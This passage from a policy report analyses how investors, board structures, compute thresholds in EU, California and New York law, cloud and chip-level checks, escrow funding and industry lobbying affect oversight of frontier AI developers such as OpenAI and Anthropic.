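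Anthropic has enough money to withstand some delay, though. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover almost two years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months. The share sale brought in roughly $79 billion more, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. A developer with that much money does not need any one funder's next payment, although it may still need a particular supplier's chips.

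All six companies sell chips, chip manufacturing or cloud capacity, so they have reason to want Anthropic to keep buying compute. Amazon and Google each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If either company halted Anthropic's work over a safety breach and Anthropic's value fell 10 per cent as a result, that company would lose more than $10 billion on its shares, plus any lost cloud sales. The earlier worked example shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

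### Deadlines, gigawatts and artificial general intelligence

Some investors have made part of their funding depend on the developer meeting their conditions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a nonprofit-controlled subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Investors wanted a more conventional company. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, press reports said investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion and announced that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

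OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained conditions of their own. The SoftBank term was precise, and OpenAI could not have hidden a missed deadline. SoftBank could still have waived the term, but OpenAI met the deadline, so it is unknown whether SoftBank would have done so. OpenAI also wanted the new structure for its own reasons, so its compliance is weak evidence that the penalty worked. The deadline did affect the talks with the two states, because a long delay could cost OpenAI $20 billion.

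Chip companies have linked payments to installing hardware. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest. The following month, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets.

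Under both arrangements, OpenAI gains by buying and installing chips quickly, however it uses them. In principle, it could meet every milestone while delaying a model for further tests or using the chips for safety research. But each new gigawatt costs money to run, so a developer that builds quickly soon needs more revenue.

One term in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI favoured OpenAI. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, so it could have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, from the company's most advanced models by declaring AGI. Microsoft therefore had reason to dispute any such declaration.

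OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

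| Term | What the developer does to gain from it | How easily the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring deadline | Changes its legal form on time | Easily, because the change is public |
| Gigawatt milestone | Buys and installs chips quickly | Easily, because the investor supplied the chips |
| Minimum cloud spending | Makes profitable use of capacity it must pay for anyway | Easily, because the investor sends the bill |
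| Equal treatment of a partner's cloud | Launches there as early as anywhere else | Easily, because launches are public |
| Licence that ends at AGI | Declares that it has reached AGI | With difficulty, because people disagree about what counts |

### Safety conditions

None of the key terms that FTC staff list makes money or compute depend on a safety test, and neither do the restructuring deadline or the two gigawatt deals. The closest term is in the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase limits what Microsoft may do with the models but adds no requirement for OpenAI. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, a company spokesperson spoke of regular meetings to strengthen collaboration on safety and security, but such meetings are not a condition of investment.

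Investors may have set safety conditions that the FTC staff did not report. The staff were studying competition, in only three partnerships, and had no reason to look for safety conditions. A condition could be in a passage they redacted or in a separate letter between the parties. An investor could also have enforced one without outsiders hearing of it, since a private company that settles a dispute with a funder does not want to publicize it. The known contracts show only that the conditions companies disclose are commercial, so they cannot be used to test the prediction that funders enforce commercial conditions more readily than safety conditions.

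A safety condition could use existing kinds of contract terms. A contract that delays a model's launch until the model is ready on a partner's cloud could also delay the launch until an outside laboratory has tested it. Investors also already pay in instalments. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a weak source from a commercial website, reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, including instalments that depend on milestones. Those milestones could include a safety test.

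Deciding whether the developer has passed is harder. A gigawatt of installed chips is easy to verify, but engineers can disagree about whether a model is safe, just as they can about whether it is AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI appointed a panel to deal with the AGI question, and a funder that cared enough about safety could do the same.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that developers first publish who can stop a system, and later sign contracts that give an outsider that power. They doubt that investors will push for this unprompted, because financial markets "have priced speed, not risk". They base that claim on how much money companies have committed and offer no study of investors' decisions, but it fits the terms in the table, most of which pay developers to build or sell more. They also write that independent evaluators at most laboratories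 can warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

Investors still have a financial reason to be cautious. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expects the damages from a catastrophic incident to be too large to insure. Shareholders would then bear the loss up to the value of their shares, so they ought to want tests that prevent such an incident. Like the large shareholder in the earlier example, they do not have this motive to prevent harm that falls on outsiders.

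### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. The board had the legal right to make both decisions. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

Five days later Altman was chief executive again. Fan and Nguyen trace the reversal through press reports:

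- 18 November. Sources said the board already wanted Altman and Brockman back, because investors and employees were pressing it.
- 19 November. The board instead appointed an interim chief executive from outside, Emmett Shear.
- 20 November. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board brought both men back and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.
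- 22 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their posts, without seats on the board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Microsoft's leverage came mostly from its alternatives to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He also said Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work. This may have been partly bluster, since the people still worked for OpenAI. But an offer to hire them was highly credible, because Microsoft would have been glad to have them. Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have hurt Microsoft's own investment and products, and the job offer made it unnecessary to threaten that.

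The board was in a much weaker position. Without its staff, OpenAI would still have owned its models and name, but would have had almost nobody to develop them. The employees risked little once Microsoft had promised them work. Nobody can say whether Microsoft or the staff mattered more, since each made the other's threat stronger. The staff might have won without Microsoft, because other AI companies would have wanted to hire them too, but Microsoft would probably have found it harder to win without the staff.

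The episode shows that a board can lose a decision within days when its main funder and nearly all its staff oppose it, even if neither has a vote. It does not clearly show whether investors will override a safety decision, because accounts of the dispute differ. The board cited Altman's lack of candour. One source told reporters that the directors were split between those who favoured commercial products and those who put the nonprofit mission first. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

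Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The committee could make sure that directors hear about dangers, but if it ordered a halt that the staff and the main funder opposed, it would be no more able to resist them than OpenAI's board was.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to keep its investors from gaining control in the first place. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its shares into five classes:

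| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including on the other directors | No |
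| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to thezvi, so neither can vote those shares to remove a director who delays a profitable model. An investor who bought every Class A share would still have less than half the general vote and no say over the four directors the Trust elects.

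Anthropic warns investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning also protects Anthropic, because a shareholder who loses money through a safety delay will find it harder to claim they weren't told of the risk.

Critics doubt that the Trust has as much power as its majority suggests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it chose, or replace them. thezvi argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for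 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders and employees lose their special shares. In thezvi's view, the Trust would run Anthropic only after that.

thezvi also calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". There is some support for this in the appointments that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists. The Trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of a pharmaceutical company, Novartis, and a former White House official. People from medicine and government may well be good at asking whether a company has tested a product properly. They are likely to need others to tell them what the tests of a frontier model can miss, and many of those who know work for Anthropic.

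Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from some requirements for independent committees. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance.

Anthropic says in its registration statement that it intends the Trust to operate independently, and that the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It also says that if the Trust's special shares ended up with someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Those provisions constrain the directors, but only loosely, because directors who must balance several interests can defend many different decisions, and under Delaware law only shareholders can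 sue to enforce the balance.

At the listing in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. His statement seems to conflict with thezvi's reading of the S-1, in which Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but will not slow the pace of development unless the rest of the industry does. Perhaps both are true, if he meant that Anthropic would delay a model it thought unsafe but would not slow down merely to ease competition. No funder has said that it would withhold anything if he broke his pledge.

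Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they can still influence it as large shareholders and suppliers. The events at OpenAI suggest that an investor doesn't need votes if it can offer the staff jobs. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, the founders and many employees might leave with him, and several of Anthropic's investors could offer them jobs and compute. The Trust would have one advantage over OpenAI's board, because Anthropic has enough cash to survive for a while without new investment. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. A convincing test of the Trust's power would be a decision that still stood a month after the founders, the staff and the main suppliers had all opposed it.

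## Technical analysis: conditions based on computing power

Investors can tie payments to installed chips because chips are easy to count, and legislators have tied safety duties to compute for a similar reason. Regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that people often discover those abilities only after the developer has trained or released the model. Developers have to plan their compute in advance, so a compute threshold lets a law apply before the model exists. It also spares companies that could never afford a training run above the threshold. The weakness is that the European Union, California and New York all rely on developers to count their own compute.

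### Three thresholds and the duties above them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. The table draws on AGORA's copy of California's statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of New York's, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

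| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice to the authorities | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | None about compute | Large developers name their owners and contacts |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce its risks, keep it secure | Publish a report with each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same as California |
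| Incident reports | Serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million | $1 million at first, up to $3 million for later violations |

In both states, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue of more than about $500 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that affiliates could include major investors. But California's statute defines an affiliate by control, so a cloud company with only non-voting shares would probably not count. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its new office, which should make it harder to blame a tight state budget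 for a lack of inspectors.

The United States also briefly had a national reporting rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says a 2023 executive order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a data centre. According to Belfield, who wrote while the order was in force, companies had to report planned training runs, security measures, safety test results, large data centres and large jobs that foreign customers ran on American clouds. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

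### Working out whether a model is above the threshold

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

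6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the American ones. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation should include only those.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. Suppose a developer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If it achieves 40 per cent of the top speed, the total is

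40,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This run is above all three thresholds. But it reaches 10^26 only if the chips achieve at least about 32 per cent of their top speed. At 30 per cent, a run on the same chips over the same dates would fall below the American thresholds. So an outsider who knows how many chips the developer rented, and for how long, still can't tell whether the law applies.

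This cluster would have been below the revoked order's reporting threshold for data centres, which corresponds to 100,000 such chips. A developer could therefore have trained a model that it had to report without having to report the data centre.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. Developers can use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. A developer that generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers.

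A developer that crosses the EU threshold must explain its estimate to the Commission. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides, and promising to make the model safer does not exempt it.

Developers don't have to reveal how much compute they used in either California's public report on a new model or New York's disclosure statement. Outsiders can therefore disagree about whether either law applies to anyone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model reaches 10^26 and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, of 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and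 consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

### What training compute leaves out

Caputo argues that these laws assume the compute they count tracks a model's abilities, and that this assumption may be failing. Developers used to improve models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They now also improve results through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, and by using more compute during inference, when the model answers. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when some researchers thought pretraining was running out of useful data, and he acknowledged that others disagreed. His objection applies either way, because a threshold becomes less accurate whenever abilities come from compute it does not count.

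The problem of counting reinforcement learning is easier to fix than that of counting inference. California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. At inference, our 400-billion-parameter model uses roughly 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

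Developers can also pass a larger model's abilities to a smaller one through distillation, which trains the smaller model on the larger one's output. The guidelines don't require the developer to count the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on them takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total of 9.8 × 10^24 is just below the EU threshold, although the larger model's training compute was far above it.

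The Commission might argue that the smaller model is covered too, because the guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's life. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited time need a simple way to decide whom to watch. California cannot designate models this way, so its legislature would have to change the definition.

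Mehta proposes multiplying a model's compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, the result would be 6 × 10^24. This is a better guide to how much damage a model could do, but it gives the developer more to argue about. If the developer persuaded officials that the model's reach was 0.05, the result would fall by half. A compute threshold is cruder, but disputes about it concern a physical quantity.

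### How the EU has enforced its rules so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not penalise anyone during the first year of the new duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

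The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

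More than 30 companies received a request. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests come before any formal investigation. The Commission has not named the recipients, and it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. By that account, most of the requests may have concerned copyright and transparency. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and none of these sources reports a fine.

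Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Similarly, the AI Office concentrates on whether companies that sign its voluntary code of practice follow it, while those that don't sign can expect more requests. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, since the office presumably knows less about companies that don't talk to it. It also means a developer can face fewer formal questions by being on good terms with its regulator. This is not evidence of capture, but if the office later dropped cases against the same companies, the informal talks would be worth examining for an explanation.

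Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The office has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who has seen the training logs may be best placed to expose a false compute estimate.

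The fines look small next to what a breach could be worth. A company with Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue in all four quarters would face a maximum EU fine of about $2 billion, less than half of the $5 billion that the hypothetical developer gained by skipping its tests. California's law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter.

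Withdrawing a model from the European market could cost its developer much more than a fine would. But it would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, so the Commission may be reluctant to order it.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips, how many they rent and for how long. It can also measure the chips' electricity use and the traffic between machines. It normally can't see how many parameters a model has, how many tokens the developer trains it on, or how many models the work will produce. It also can't always tell whether a job is training. Pretraining tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, while inference rises and falls with user demand. Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference, because the model has to produce many answers to learn from, so it is probably harder to recognise from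 outside.

If the developer splits the 40,000-chip run equally between two cloud companies, each handles about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer's legal duties don't change, because the law counts the total, but neither cloud company sees a run above 10^26. The developer can also train the halves one after the other, by pausing training halfway, copying the model to the second company's machines and continuing there. To keep each part below the EU's lower threshold, it would need at least thirteen suppliers.

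A regulator could detect a training run split between cloud companies by collecting reports from all of them and adding up each customer's jobs. The companies would first have to check who their customers really are, as banks do, because a developer could otherwise rent chips through two subsidiaries with different names. They would also have to report jobs well below the legal threshold. Reporting every job above 10^25 operations would cover both halves of the split run, but also anyone who used 3,200 of these chips for 90 days, including many customers with no frontier model.

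New York's law exempts companies that only host other companies' models. The revoked US order required cloud companies to report their large data centres, but they had to report a customer's large jobs only if the customer was foreign. Customer checks also miss developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta.

Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used. In one version, taken from earlier work by Shavit, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the developer's data, but also can't tell whether the chip was training a secret model or processing a customer's question. A late response is therefore a reason to inspect the data centre, and Belfield expects that regulators will eventually need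 inspections.

### When the cloud company has a stake

If Amazon or Google reported a suspicious training run at Anthropic, the company that reported it could lose cloud sales and some of the value of its stake in Anthropic. It might persuade itself that a run at 9.8 × 10^25 operations was below the threshold, especially if the total depended on an uncertain estimate of chip use.

A cloud company that competes with its customer might report too readily. Google, for example, develops its own frontier models, so it might gain if a regulator delayed Anthropic's next one. It could also use what it learned from the checks to plan its own products. A competitor's motive to report doesn't reliably cancel out an investor's motive to stay silent, because the latter may be strongest just when the developer's model is most valuable. Customers also have good reason to refuse a competitor closer access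 to their work, even if that access would make the checks more accurate.

Leaving the cloud company as little judgement as possible would help. It could automatically send the regulator the number of chips and hours each customer used, and the regulator could interpret the figures. The regulator could compare these records with evidence from companies that own no part of the developer. With cooling, 40,000 chips like the H100 use roughly 50 to 60 megawatts, so an electricity supplier should notice a cluster that the cloud company left out of its records, though the supplier would not know what the chips were doing.

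### Checks on the chip itself

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, if the owner extracted the key, a different machine could reply while the chip was somewhere else.

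Location checks suit conditions about where a chip may go, such as those in export licences. They reveal little about safety tests, because a chip that has stayed in the right building can still train an undeclared model. Belfield would begin with simpler measures, such as a unique number for each advanced chip, a register of owners and random audits. Features added to the chip would come later, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the chip.

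US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. That August, Nvidia publicly opposed building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check does not need the ability to turn a chip off, so this objection applies most directly to stronger proposals. Still, any remote feature needs secure software, and foreign buyers may fear that a government will later demand more. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because these buyers might choose another supplier.

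### Newest chips only for developers under oversight

Belfield proposes that governments let companies accumulate the newest AI chips only if the companies accept oversight of their training runs. Internationally, a country would have to adopt certified rules for frontier AI before it could import such chips. He argues this is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. At many steps, only one to three companies can do the work, while each of the nuclear-related goods that governments jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

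A threat to withhold chips would be most credible during a shortage, when a chip maker can sell a refused order to another developer the same week and lose almost nothing. When chips are plentiful, the chip maker loses the sale and has reason to lobby for an exemption. The threat can also be repeated, because developers want each new generation of chips. A regulator that failed to act on one breach could still refuse the next order, whereas a funder that has paid for most of a project can no longer credibly threaten to stop.

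A developer that is refused new chips can still use the ones it already has. If the new chips are three times as fast, a company with 40,000 older chips would need 90 days for a run that would take 30 days on the same number of new ones. The refusal would delay each run by two months, which matters in a race between companies but does not prevent an unsafe model. The company might also rent new chips from a cloud provider, so the condition would have to cover rentals as well as sales. In the United States, such a condition would probably require a new law, since export licences apply only to foreign buyers.

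Industry would also try to influence decisions about who gets chips. The power to make those decisions closely resembles the control over entry that Stigler thought established firms wanted most from government. Established developers could support strict oversight in public while lobbying for tests that only they could afford. A compute threshold limits this danger by exempting small developers, but a company trying to join the frontier would have to pass the tests just when it most needed chips. Belfield also concedes that the case for his proposals would weaken if developers found ways to train with less compute or across many sites.

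### Funding held in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds a funder's money and pays it out when the developer meets agreed conditions. For AI, the condition could be a verified record of how the developer used its compute. Each chip would have a unique identity, sensors would record its power use, and cryptographic proofs would show that the records matched the developer's declarations without exposing its data. In the most ambitious version, a mismatch would freeze payments within milliseconds.

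A developer can't count on an escrow agent to be lenient, as it might with a funder, because the agent has no shares in the developer and loses nothing by refusing to pay. But the funder and the developer could usually agree to change the agent's instructions, just as they could agree to waive a term in an ordinary contract. To prevent this, the escrow contract would have to require the consent of someone else, such as a regulator, for any change.

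Instant penalties would also punish the developer for false alarms. If each of 40,000 sensors gave one false alarm every ten years, the system would produce about eleven a day. The agent would have to tolerate small mismatches or ask a person to review them, whom the developer could then try to persuade.

A verified record also covers only the chips in the system, so it can't show that the developer has no others elsewhere. It also doesn't show that a model passed a safety test. But it could prove that a training run crossed 10^26 operations, and the agent could then withhold the next payment until an outside laboratory had tested the model. Combining compute verification with outside testing would be more useful than verifying compute alone.

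The larger difficulty is finding a funder whose money a frontier developer needs. Charitable donors who care about AI safety mostly fund researchers and nonprofit groups, so putting their grants in escrow would not constrain such a developer. Anthropic has large cash reserves and could wait a long time for a delayed instalment. Escrow would have more effect with a younger developer that needed the next payment to keep its chips running, or in a deal where payment is already made by the gigawatt and the supplier has to verify the chips anyway.

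## Interviews, news analysis and draft laws: how industry shapes the rules

AI companies try to influence where legislators set a compute threshold and which duties apply above it. They do much of this in private, so researchers have relied mainly on what policy experts tell them and what journalists report. Researchers can also use draft laws to see what changed and election filings to see who paid.

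### Seventeen interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about US AI policy in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts at European organisations. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

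The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels through which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called each channel important.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
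| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for funding and compute |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |
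| Donations and gifts | 4 | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund candidates who shared its views |

Some of these channels are hard to distinguish from ordinary expert advice. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official may lose such an argument because the company is right, or because only the company has the figures.

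Some experts saw no serious problem yet with the revolving door, while others pointed to particular moves between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft as a policy executive, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

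Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that place duties on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer. They said less about enforcement, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One interviewee at the foundation warned that officials had let technology companies break older rules for up to ten years, and that each year without enforcement made the next seem more normal.

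Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven.

These counts reflect what a small group of informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, not whether agenda-setting changed more laws than donations did. The list of channels may have prompted some answers, and people inside the companies might have given different ones. Donations would probably rank higher today, since the largest AI election committees were formed after the interviews.

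### One hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 press articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

The researchers picked 25 of the articles at random from 100 that team members had collected. For the other 75, they searched Google News for three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned more than 24,000 results. They kept only Reuters stories, filtered these by words in the title, removed irrelevant ones by hand and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

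Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Discussion makes the final labels more consistent, but the researchers agreed so little at the start that another team could easily have arrived at different totals.

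The final count was 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common mechanisms were disregarding existing laws (17 articles) and misinterpreting them (14). The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. The researchers found no capture in 11 articles.

Many of these instances would not count as capture under the definitions of Carpenter and Moss or of Wei and colleagues. A company that ignores a privacy law has broken the law but has not turned it in its own favour. It might have captured the regulator if it had also persuaded officials to overlook the breach. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, although they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They add, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*,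 that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

The choice of articles also had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the team's own collection but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. The low Reuters count doesn't mean that lobbying is rare, because news outlets usually report lawsuits over broken laws but seldom report routine meetings with lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

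### How draft laws changed

California's SB 1047 has an unusually clear paper trail. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them, to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators offering its support if they dropped a planned new regulator and narrowed the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. The next month, legislators dropped the regulator and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.

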